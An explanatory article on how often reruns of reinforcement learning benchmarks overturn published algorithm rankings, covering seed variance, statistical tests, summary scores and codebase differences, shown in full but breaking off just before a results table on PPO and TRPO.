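# How often benchmark reruns overturn earlier rankings of reinforcement learning algorithms

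## How reinforcement learning algorithms are ranked, and what it means to overturn a ranking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games, control robots, and fine-tune language models. Much of the field's literature proposes new algorithms, usually supported by a table in which the new algorithm scores higher than its predecessors on a *benchmark*, a shared set of test tasks. In several studies since 2017, researchers have retrained the same algorithms with more repetitions or under more equal conditions, and have often found a different order or no clear order. How often this happens depends on what counts as a change in the order, which in turn depends on how the tables are produced.

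### Agents, runs and returns

The *agent* is the program that learns. At each step it receives an observation from its environment, such as a screen image or the joint angles of a simulated robot, picks an action, and gets back a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is its rule for picking actions, and is now nearly always a neural network. Most benchmark tasks come in episodes, such as one game from start to game over, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less, but benchmark tables report the undiscounted total. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that researchers therefore score agents on a somewhat different objective from the one most of them optimise.

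One algorithm can produce any number of agents. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a comparison from animal research in which the agent is one rat in a maze and the algorithm is more like the rat's subspecies. Agents from the same algorithm differ because training starts from random network weights, and because an agent's early actions affect which data it sees next.

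A *run* is one complete training, from random weights to a final score. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, so different seeds give different runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) notes that even the same seed can give different runs, because machine-learning software on graphics processors is not fully deterministic.

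*Hyperparameters* are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Patterson and colleagues use the term "fully-specified algorithm" only when every hyperparameter has a value. This matters for rankings because an experiment can only measure fully specified algorithms, while a paper's main claim is usually about the algorithm in general. A *baseline* is an existing algorithm that a paper compares its new one against.

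In the standard setting, the agent gathers its own data by interacting with the environment. In *offline* learning, the algorithm has to produce a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, from people, scripts or earlier agents, without trying anything out. This is useful where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous. Researchers usually still test the finished policy in the environment, so offline algorithms are compared in the same sort of table.

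### The benchmarks and the algorithms

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and in its control tasks the agent moves a simple simulated body. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Swimmer is a jointed chain in fluid. The Atari benchmark is a set of about 60 old console games, which agents play through an emulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. The standard training length is 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. In the StarCraft team battles, each agent controls one unit and usually sees only that unit's surroundings, and the units must beat an enemy squad together. The common collections of recorded behaviour for offline learning are D4RL and its maintained successor, Minari.

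Researchers very often test three algorithms on MuJoCo. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) improves the policy in steps and limits how much each step can change it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) replaces that limit with a simpler penalty or clipping rule. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns to estimate the return from each action and trains the policy to choose actions with high estimates.

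The deep Q-network (DQN), the starting point on Atari, estimates the value of each joystick move from the screen image. Rainbow adds six later extensions to DQN. QMIX, a method for teams, gives each agent its own value estimate and merges these into one for the whole team. Behaviour cloning, the simplest offline method, trains a network to predict which action the recorded player took and, in its basic form, ignores reward.

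### From training runs to first place

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, compared eight agents on 57 Atari games. Their results table is convenient to follow because they documented most of their choices. Five of the agents are DQN with one or two of the six extensions. The other three are DQN itself, Rainbow, and A3C, a separate algorithm that trains on many copies of the game in parallel.

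| Agent | Median score, idle starts | Median score, human starts | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% | own runs |
| Distributional DQN | 164% | 125% | own runs |
| Dueling double DQN | 151% | 117% | copied from its paper |
| Prioritised double DQN | 140% | 128% | copied from its paper |
| Noisy DQN | 118% | 102% | own runs |
| Double DQN | 117% | 110% | copied from its paper |
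| DQN | 79% | 68% | copied from the paper on dueling networks |
| A3C | not given | 116% | copied from its paper |

Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow on each game for 200 million frames, which took about ten days on one graphics processor, so one pass through all 57 games takes around 570 processor-days. Agarwal and colleagues report that the published Rainbow scores come from a single run, and the computing time largely explains why. Hessel and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for every game. They began with the values from each extension's original paper and then adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, for example by comparing three learning rates.

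An agent's performance rises and falls during training, so its score depends on when it is tested. Hessel and colleagues paused learning every million steps to test the agent, then retested the best snapshot at the end of training. Others average the scores from the last stretch of training episodes. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, prefer the average because reporting the best policy biases the score. Retesting the best snapshot removes some of the luck, but the score still reflects peak performance, which helps unstable algorithms more than steady ones.

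Scores also depend on where the final test episodes start. Atari games are deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorise a winning sequence of moves. To counter this, Hessel and colleagues started episodes either with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, or from positions that human experts had reached. Rainbow's median score was 223% with the idle moves and 153% from the human positions. They treat such a gap as a sign of how far an agent has over-fitted to the paths it usually takes.

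**Normalising.** Raw scores from different games cannot sensibly go into one average, because a good score is in the tens in one game and in the hundreds of thousands in another. The usual remedy is to rescale each score between two reference points:

normalised score = (agent's score − random agent's score) / (reference score − random agent's score)

For the MuJoCo task Hopper, *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of 18.8 and an "optimal" return of 3,226, so an agent with a return of 1,622 gets a normalised score of 0.50.

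This rescaling cannot change the order of the algorithms on a single task, but it can change their order across tasks because it affects how much a point on each task counts. The upper reference can also be weaker than its name suggests. On Atari, "human" means a games tester who worked with the DQN team, and Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that the median world record is about 4,400% on that scale. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines the "expert" in each offline dataset as whoever generated the data, so a score of 100% represents poor play if a poor player generated the dataset.

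Hessel and colleagues summarised each agent's scores by taking the median over the 57 Atari games. They thought the mean less informative because it is dominated by a few games, such as Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude above the human reference. But Agarwal and colleagues observe that an agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median. They recommend the *interquartile mean* (IQM), the average of the middle half of all scores. When they applied several summary statistics to well-known Atari results, the order of the algorithms changed with the statistic.

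Scores summarized with different statistics also can't be compared directly. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more improvements to Rainbow and reported an interquartile mean of 7.4 times the human reference on 60 games. The new agent is surely much stronger, but comparing 7.4 with Rainbow's median of 2.23 on 57 games does not show how much stronger.

Evaluation practice has improved in some papers. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) reports 30 seeds per method, takes each run's score from the last 200 policy updates, and averages the normalised results over tasks. But it covers only three tasks, and the ranking can still depend on how the results are summarised.

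Five of the eight rows in the Rainbow table are copied from older papers. DQN's row comes from a third party, since the DQN paper had not covered all 57 games. Copying scores saves months of computing, and the people who invented a baseline probably tuned it better than a rival would. But copying assumes that the older experiment ran under the same conditions.

How much can that assumption cost? *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) reports a median of 205.7% for a faster variant, beside two published results for "Rainbow" itself on the same 53 games. One is 231.0%, from Hessel and colleagues. The other is 145.8%, from a code library called Dopamine, whose Rainbow leaves out three of the six extensions. The new agent loses to one Rainbow and comfortably beats the other. (The paper prints both, to its authors' credit; an author who copied only the lower number would have had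 a new record.)

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect of test rules more directly. They trained Rainbow again under stricter Atari rules: the emulator randomly repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time, the agent got no signal when it lost a life, and it had to choose among all 18 joystick actions. Rainbow's median score, measured against human world records, fell from 4.20% to 2.61%. That 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. Most of these games had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a copied score can evidently be off by about as much as the gap between the algorithms being compared. Omi and colleagues mention a similar problem in offline reinforcement learning, where researchers have sometimes copied results across different versions of the same environment.

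Hessel and colleagues concluded from their experiments that Rainbow was the new state of the art. Patterson and colleagues treat a ranking as an implicit recommendation to use the winner on similar problems. They doubt that anyone can support a claim of general superiority except in very rare cases, because nobody has defined the space of problems it would have to cover. That objection seems right, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that one algorithm beats another on these 57 games under these rules, which is the claim most later studies test.

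### What a later study can show

A later study *overturns* a ranking when it reverses the published order or reduces it to a tie. These findings are quite different, so it helps to say which one occurred each time.

A clear reversal occurred on Atari 100k, a short version of the Atari benchmark with 26 games and about two hours of play per game. In published scores, CURL ranked above DER, a variant of Rainbow for small amounts of data. Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 new runs of each. They also noticed that CURL's published result was based on maximum scores instead of the usual measure, performance at the end of training. When they scored DER by CURL's rule, DER scored far above CURL's published result, and they concluded that DER was the better algorithm.

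Ties are harder to define. Two algorithms almost never get exactly the same average, so a tie means that the data don't show which is better. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), a comparison of offline methods for teams of agents, puts the highest mean in bold and stars any result that is not statistically significantly different from it. Agarwal and colleagues use confidence intervals instead. M-IQN, another descendant of DQN, had a higher reported median than Dopamine's Rainbow, but the two 95% intervals overlap heavily.

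However, overlapping intervals do not prove that two algorithms are equally good. Patterson and colleagues warn that comparing separate intervals is a weak test. If both algorithms use the same seeds, the difference within each pair of runs can reveal a gap that the separate intervals hide. With more runs, some ties would presumably become rankings again.

Sometimes a ranking holds but its explanation changes. In a *changed explanation*, the new algorithm really does score higher, but the gain comes from something other than the idea originally credited for it. Castro describes how this can happen. DQN originally used the RMSProp optimiser (the routine that adjusts the network's weights), and a later study improved DQN significantly just by switching to a newer optimiser, Adam. Rainbow also uses Adam, so some of its lead over the old DQN numbers may not come from its six extensions.

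Researchers usually test how much each component of an algorithm contributes with an *ablation*, in which they remove one component and train again. Hessel and colleagues did this for each of Rainbow's six components. Median performance fell sharply without prioritised replay, which revisits surprising experiences more often, or without multi-step returns, which use several rewards in each update. Removing the dueling network made no significant difference overall. These results don't change Rainbow's rank, but they matter to anyone deciding which component to build on.

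Finally, a ranking may hold only under stated conditions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained four algorithms on several MuJoCo tasks. On HalfCheetah, the average returns were 5,037 for DDPG, 3,888 for ACKTR (a relative of TRPO), 3,043 for PPO and about 1,250 for TRPO. On Hopper the order was reversed, with TRPO at 2,965, PPO at 2,715, ACKTR at 2,546 and DDPG at 1,632. A paper that tested only HalfCheetah could correctly rank DDPG first on that task. The Hopper result does not overturn that ranking, but it shows that the ranking should specify the task.

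### Reruns, reanalyses and repeated seeds

A *rerun* trains the algorithms again, while a *reanalysis* applies new statistics to the old runs. Agarwal and colleagues reran each algorithm 100 times on Atari 100k and reanalysed existing results for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks. Most of those existing results included scores for individual runs. They estimated how likely each algorithm was to hold each rank, and found that most did not consistently rank above the algorithms they were supposed to improve on.

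Reanalyzing existing runs takes few resources and can show that the evidence was weak from the start. It cannot reveal that the original team trained a baseline badly, because it relies on those same runs. A rerun can reveal this, but it involves new choices of code and tuning, so when it contradicts the original paper, the second team may be the one that implemented or tuned an algorithm badly.

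Rerunning the original code with the original seeds is a much weaker test than getting statistically similar values with a new implementation or reaching the same conclusion in a different experimental set-up. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019) distinguish the three in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, and call success at the first "methods reproducibility". In an image classification experiment, they trained eight types of network to recognise handwritten digits, repeated the training with different random starting weights, and found that the order of the eight changed greatly from one trial to the next. Everyone who uses the same seed gets the same winner, which may have won only because of that seed. An exact match is therefore good evidence that the published code produced the published table, but almost no evidence about which algorithm is better.

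### Kendall's tau

With two algorithms, a ranking either survives or it doesn't. With more, some pairs may keep their order while others swap, and *Kendall's tau* measures how much of the order is left. Take every possible pair of algorithms. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. With n algorithms there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties

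tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. The share of pairs of algorithms that changed order is (1 − tau)/2.

Suppose a paper ranks five algorithms A, B, C, D, E, and a rerun ranks them B, A, C, D, E. Of the ten pairs, nine keep their order and one, A and B, swaps, so tau = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The rankings agree closely by this measure, but the winner has changed, and the winner is usually the paper's main finding. Swapping D and E instead would also give 0.8, but few readers would notice.

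In the Rainbow table, by contrast, Rainbow is first in both columns, but tau is lower than in the invented example. Seven of the table's agents have scores for both kinds of start, which makes 21 pairs. Three pairs swap order between the columns: prioritised double DQN overtakes both the distributional and the dueling agent, and double DQN overtakes Noisy DQN. Tau is therefore (18 − 3)/21, or about 0.71. For the four algorithms that Henderson and colleagues tested, tau between HalfCheetah and Hopper is −1.

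Tau also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores. Each reversed pair counts equally, whether the two algorithms were half a point apart or were the best and the worst. Variants of the formula allow for ties, but researchers still have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie. A tally of changed winners and an average tau can therefore give very different impressions of the same reruns.

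## Differences between training runs of the same algorithm

Two training runs can share the same algorithm, code, hyperparameters and task and still end with very different scores. If a paper compares two algorithms on a handful of runs each, some of the measured gap is due to chance, and a rerun can reverse the order even if neither experiment contained an error. How often this should happen depends on the true gap, the spread between runs and the number of runs.

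### Ten runs of TRPO

In the best-known demonstration, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot return against training time, within each group. The two average curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the data, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, that p-value means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than twice in a thousand tries.

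Five runs was a normal number at the time. Of seven earlier papers that Henderson and colleagues checked, four used three or five runs, one used between three and nine, and two averaged only their best few runs. If scores follow a bell curve, averaging only the best five of ten runs raises the result by about 0.74 standard deviations without any change to the algorithm.

The strength of the TRPO evidence depends partly on how the team split the runs. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and anyone who looked through all of them could find a striking one. Henderson and colleagues state in their supplement that they split the runs at random. But they did the same with TRPO on Hopper and with DDPG on both tasks, so the HalfCheetah result is one of four comparisons. Four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. *Reproducibility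 of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives exactly the same t and p for HalfCheetah, so this is evidently one experiment published twice. It also gives the TRPO result on Hopper, which is not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

The published t-value of −9.09 and its p-value appear to be averages over many tests along the learning curve. Both papers describe an average t-test over the whole of training, and an ordinary t-test comparing five final scores with five others would give a p-value of about 0.00002 for that t-value. The bigger problem is that neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent, because a run that is ahead after 1,000 updates is nearly always still ahead after 1,001. The experiment has only ten independent observations, one per run,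 however many points the curves have.

The t-value is also suspiciously large. Splitting ten normally distributed scores into the best five and the worst five, the most extreme split possible, typically gives a t of only about 4. Either these runs fell into two clusters, or the tests counted individual episodes as separate runs. The second explanation is plausible because Islam and colleagues describe another of their t-tests as using "sample rollouts", meaning episodes.

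So the p-value deserves little weight. The experiment still shows that two five-run averages of one algorithm can differ enough to look like a discovery, but it can't show how often this happens. (Later accounts have also enlarged it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a test of five algorithms, including TD3 and SAC, on six tasks. Henderson and colleagues tested neither of those two, which other researchers published the following year.)

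### How often the worse algorithm leads

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2". The comparison gave p = 0.031, a false positive.

They also measured how often such errors occur by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG variant and testing them against each other. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. A proper test on final scores therefore keeps false positives roughly under control, even with five runs per group.

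Many published rankings rest only on which average is higher, though, and for those a different error matters: the worse algorithm may simply come out ahead. Suppose that both algorithms have the same standard deviation σ between runs, that the true gap is d standard deviations, and that each algorithm gets n runs. The average of n runs varies with a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages varies with σ√(2/n). If that difference is approximately normal (bell-shaped), then

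P(worse algorithm leads) = Φ(−d√(n/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a gap of half a standard deviation and five runs each, d√(n/2) is 0.79 and the worse algorithm leads about 21% of the time. Two independent comparisons disagree when exactly one of them gets the order wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.215 × 0.785, or about 0.34.

The table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Its last column comes from simulations in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019).

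| True gap, in standard deviations | Worse algorithm leads (5 runs each) | Two comparisons disagree (5 runs each) | Two comparisons disagree (10 runs each) | Welch's test detects the gap (5 runs each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | either leads, 50% | 50% | 50% | no gap to detect |
| 0.5 | 21% | 34% | 23% | 9% |
| 1 | 6% | 11% | 3% | 27% |

If the true gap is half a standard deviation, one rerun in three will reverse the original order even when neither team makes a mistake. Gaps of this size are realistic even when the choice between algorithms matters. When Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, two standard control algorithms, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, SAC led by 0.93 standard deviations.

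These figures assume that comparisons are published regardless of which algorithm leads, but researchers mostly publish when their new algorithm leads. Among those published leads, five-run reruns would reverse 21% if the new algorithm is truly half a standard deviation better, 50% if it is no better, and 79% if it is half a standard deviation worse and led by chance. The reversal rate in the literature therefore depends heavily on how many proposed algorithms are real improvements, which nobody knows.

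### How many runs a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per algorithm is approximately

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap in the same units as σ. This gives 63 runs for a gap of half a standard deviation and 16 for a full one. Halving the gap quadruples the runs. The 2019 simulations fit the formula: with a half-deviation gap, 50 runs had 69% power and 100 runs had 94%. As rules of thumb, Colas and colleagues suggest about 100 runs for a gap of half a standard deviation, 20 for one and 5 to 10 for two.

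*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning post-training, applies the same reasoning to its own measurements. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per configuration, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100, which implies a standard deviation (σ) of roughly 5 points. The paper warns that σ must be measured across independent runs, not across checkpoints of a single run. The TRPO test above seems to reflect a similar confusion.

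More runs can also reveal a real difference that fewer runs miss. In their 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the network's weights. With five runs each on HalfCheetah, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (Welch's test, p = 0.1). They calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with ten. A two-sided test would miss it more often. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p fell to 0.0037.

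The formula requires σ, which small pilot studies tend to underestimate. In one example from Colas and colleagues, a researcher with an unlucky five-run pilot would plan for 7 runs when the comparison requires 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most papers use for their final results.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced *CRAX*, a benchmark for agents that must collect reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. Its simulator is fast enough that they could run eight methods 20 times on each of eight tasks. With only three runs, they could not determine how the methods ranked. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval, as a share of the average score, shrank from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 runs than with three because the first three runs happened to agree, which a reader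 could not have known from those three runs alone.

Scores also do not always follow a bell curve. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses a language model to evolve new reinforcement learning algorithms and tests them on tasks including MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A run either solves the task, with a return of about −130, or fails with exactly −200. One evolved algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs, two of which failed, and −144.9 over ten runs, two of which failed. If the true failure rate is 20%, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time. The baseline failed in all ten of its runs, so the evolved algorithm ranked above it on either average. But an algorithm that reliably scored −160 would have ranked above the evolved one on the three-run average and below it on the ten-run average.

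When researchers keep the best of many candidates, the winner's recorded score is partly luck. The *RLDISCOVER* team retrained its PPO and DQN winners, and the retrained versions scored slightly lower on seven of nine tasks.

### A hundred runs of five Atari agents

The calculations so far cover a single task. Averaging over a whole benchmark cancels some of the luck, and Agarwal and colleagues measured how much remains. They trained five algorithms that build on Rainbow (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. Including some extra checks, the project took 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time. They then repeatedly drew samples of three, five or ten from the 100 runs to see what a paper with that many runs might have reported.

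Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs and ranked algorithms by their median score over the games. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that 50 to 100 runs were needed, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought sufficient, because medians from smaller samples varied too much. In one test they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. They needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement in the median and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they did not change the copy's scores, the two could still appear to differ by 20% with 100 runs.

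Small samples also bias the median. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its average lead over a version of DrQ. The direction and size of this bias differ between algorithms, so it doesn't cancel out when two algorithms use the same number of runs.

OTR had a higher reported median than DER, but the 100 new runs suggest that DER may be the better of the two. The new runs also reversed CURL's published lead over DER. That lead came mainly from how CURL was scored, not from luck between runs. CURL's developers took the best score from ten tests during training, so lucky tests and brief peaks could raise the result.

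A third algorithm, SUNRISE, had a similar advantage because its developers had tried eight hyperparameter settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and kept the best. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same selection to DER, using a hyperparameter that had no effect, and found that selection alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's lead.

More runs sometimes confirmed a ranking that had looked doubtful. SPR's lead over DER is not significant with 5 to 15 runs but becomes clear with more, so reporting a tie from a small rerun would have been misleading.

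### Getting more from a few runs

Few groups can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools that work with about three to ten.

One robust summary score is the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the pooled scores from every run on every game. With 26 games and five runs, it averages the middle 65 of 130 scores. It changes much less with the number of runs than the median does. When the number of runs rises from three to 100, SPR's expected median shifts by 0.05 and its interquartile mean by 0.006. But the interquartile mean can exclude all the scores from games on which an agent always does badly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest reporting the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall from a target such as human performance.

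The second tool is a confidence interval from a *stratified bootstrap*, which uses the existing runs as a stand-in for all the runs that might have happened:

1. For each game separately, draw as many scores as there were runs, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

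Agarwal and colleagues tested their bootstrap intervals by drawing small samples from 200 runs of DER and counting how often the intervals contained the value computed from all 200. The intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues reject bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, but they studied single tasks, while Agarwal and colleagues pooled 26 games and so had 26 times as many scores for the same number of runs. The intervals reflect only the random variation between training runs on these particular games, and they became much wider when Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well.

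The third tool, the *performance profile*, plots the share of all runs that score above each level, with a confidence band from the same kind of bootstrap. An algorithm whose curve lies entirely above another's is better at every level, but on large benchmarks the curves often cross. On the full-length Atari benchmark, for example, IQN, another descendant of DQN, looks better than Rainbow at levels above twice the human reference score and worse below that.

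Agarwal and colleagues also suggest the *probability of improvement*, which compares algorithms X and Y directly. On each task, a researcher pairs every run of X with every run of Y and calculates the share of pairs in which X scores higher, counting ties as half. The probability of improvement is the average of these shares over all tasks.

Agarwal and colleagues applied such methods to published results on two other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, they compared nine algorithms on six tasks and found that most did not reliably outrank their predecessors, with widely overlapping intervals. They conclude that many of the reported improvements are spurious, which is slightly stronger than a reanalysis can support. The existing runs do not establish the order, but some of the improvements may still be real, as SPR's was.

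The other benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. The algorithm UCB-DrAC had been reported to improve on PLR, but with ten runs per game its probability of improvement was only 40 to 50%. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities of 50 to 70%.

The Procgen figure is the chance that a single run of UCB-DrAC beats a single run of PLR on a randomly chosen game, not the chance that the published ranking is right. If one algorithm is truly half a standard deviation better than another on every game, one run of it will beat one run of the other about 64% of the time. More runs would make the ranking more certain, but the figure would stay at 64%. A value between 50 and 70% may therefore reflect a real but modest improvement. UCB-DrAC's range lies at or below 50%, so by this measure the data don't support the claimed order. However, the measure doesn't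 account for the size of each win, so an algorithm that wins fewer games can still have the higher average if it wins them by a lot.

### Why fixed seeds do not make a ranking reliable

An obvious remedy for differences between random seeds is to fix the seeds and publish them with the code. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) went further and controlled every source of randomness in a version of DQN for the Atari game Breakout. Five runs produced exactly the same scores. They then let one source vary at a time, training five agents for each. When only the initial weights varied, the standard deviation of the final scores was 44% of their average. When only tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor varied, it was 12%, because a small change in an early update affects what the agent does, which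 changes the data it learns from next. These percentages are rough because each group had only five agents.

Training runs can differ even when researchers control the randomness. Nagarajan and colleagues ran a fully deterministic program on two machines with different processors and software versions and got two different learning curves. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between runs that shared a seed.

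In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) made training in a robot simulator repeatable when the seed is fixed. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed all ended with a return of 18.43, and their saved networks were identical. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

The five identical runs are useful for finding bugs, but they provide only as much evidence about PPO as a single run. If a rival algorithm truly averages 18.5 on this task but scores only 18.2 with the chosen seed, PPO would win by 18.43 to 18.2 every time anyone repeated the experiment, although the rival is probably better. Because the repeated runs would have no spread, a careless t-test would make the wrong answer look certain.

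Running two algorithms on the same seeds can still make a comparison more precise if their scores rise and fall together. If both algorithms' scores have variance σ² and the paired scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) argues for this method in an economic simulation with many learning agents. Pairing still requires many different seeds, and it helps little when the correlation is close to zero. On Atari, where even two runs of DER from the same seed have little in common, pairing two different algorithms would probably save very few runs.

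## Code details that papers leave out

Two teams can implement the same published algorithm with the same hyperparameters and still get different scores, because papers leave many steps unspecified and each team fills them in differently. Repeating the training reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove this difference. If a baseline is poorly implemented, more runs will give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

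### One algorithm, three codebases

Henderson and colleagues trained DDPG on HalfCheetah with three public codebases: OpenAI Baselines, rllab and rllab++. They used the same default hyperparameters for each, including networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and ran each version five times. For PPO, they used the Baselines code.

| Algorithm and code | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
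| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 | 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 2,771 | 535 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,201 | 323 |
| DDPG, rllab | 1,573 | 385 |

A researcher who took both algorithms from Baselines would rank DDPG first. One who took DDPG from rllab would rank PPO first. (Both Baselines scores are lower than in the team's comparison of tasks, which seems to use other runs.)

Comparing each gap with its standard error shows how reliable it is. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, so for DDPG and PPO from Baselines it is √(606² + 323²), or about 687. DDPG's lead of 1,997 points is 2.9 times that. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring DDPG code is 3.7 times its standard error. But PPO's lead over rllab's DDPG is only 1.2 times its standard error, which could easily be luck. The table is therefore good evidence that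 the choice of code affects scores, but only weak evidence that it reverses the order of DDPG and PPO.

A second table in the same paper strengthens the case for a reversal. It lists scores of 1,717 ± 508 for rllab++ and 1,095 ± 139 for rllab in what should be the same default set-up, while PPO stays at 2,201. PPO now leads both, and its lead over rllab's version is 3.1 times the standard error of that difference.

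TRPO varied just as much. On HalfCheetah it scored 1,939 ± 140 with its original code, 834 ± 317 with rllab and 205 ± 256 with Baselines. On Hopper, though, the Baselines version had the highest average of the three, at 2,828 ± 70, so no codebase was best on both tasks. The TRPO comparison is less controlled than the DDPG one because rllab's version predicted returns with a linear function, while the others used a neural network.

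### Nine additions to PPO

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for which lines of code gave PPO its advantage over TRPO. Researchers had usually credited that advantage to PPO's clipping rule.

Both algorithms use the ratio ρ between the new and the old policy's probability of taking an action, and the *advantage* A, an estimate of how much better that action was than expected. TRPO maximises the average of ρA while limiting the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. PPO drops the explicit limit and maximises the average of

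min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function cuts ρ off at 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once the probability of a good action has risen by 20%, raising it further earns nothing more.

The standard PPO code in Baselines does a good deal besides this. Engstrom and colleagues listed nine *code-level optimisations* that the PPO paper omits or barely mentions, and that the corresponding TRPO code lacked. The code:

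1. clips the loss of the value network, a second network that predicts future return, in a similar way to PPO's main objective;
2. divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards;
3. starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale for each layer;
4. on some tasks, lowers the learning rate as training proceeds;
5. cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10;
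6. rescales observations to a mean of zero and a variance of one;
7. cuts off extreme observations;
8. uses the tanh function between network layers;
9. shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds 0.5.

Testing every combination would take 512 set-ups. That was too many for Engstrom and colleagues to run, so they tested the 16 combinations of the first four details on Walker2d and on Humanoid, a simulated human body. For each combination, they picked the best learning rate and trained five agents. PPO reached its highest scores only with reward scaling, a falling learning rate and the special starting weights. Clipping the value loss made no comparable difference.

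### Giving TRPO the same additions

Engstrom and colleagues built the two missing versions to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the additions. PPO-M is PPO without the optimisations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate, so random variation between runs affects the results much less than in most comparisons. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

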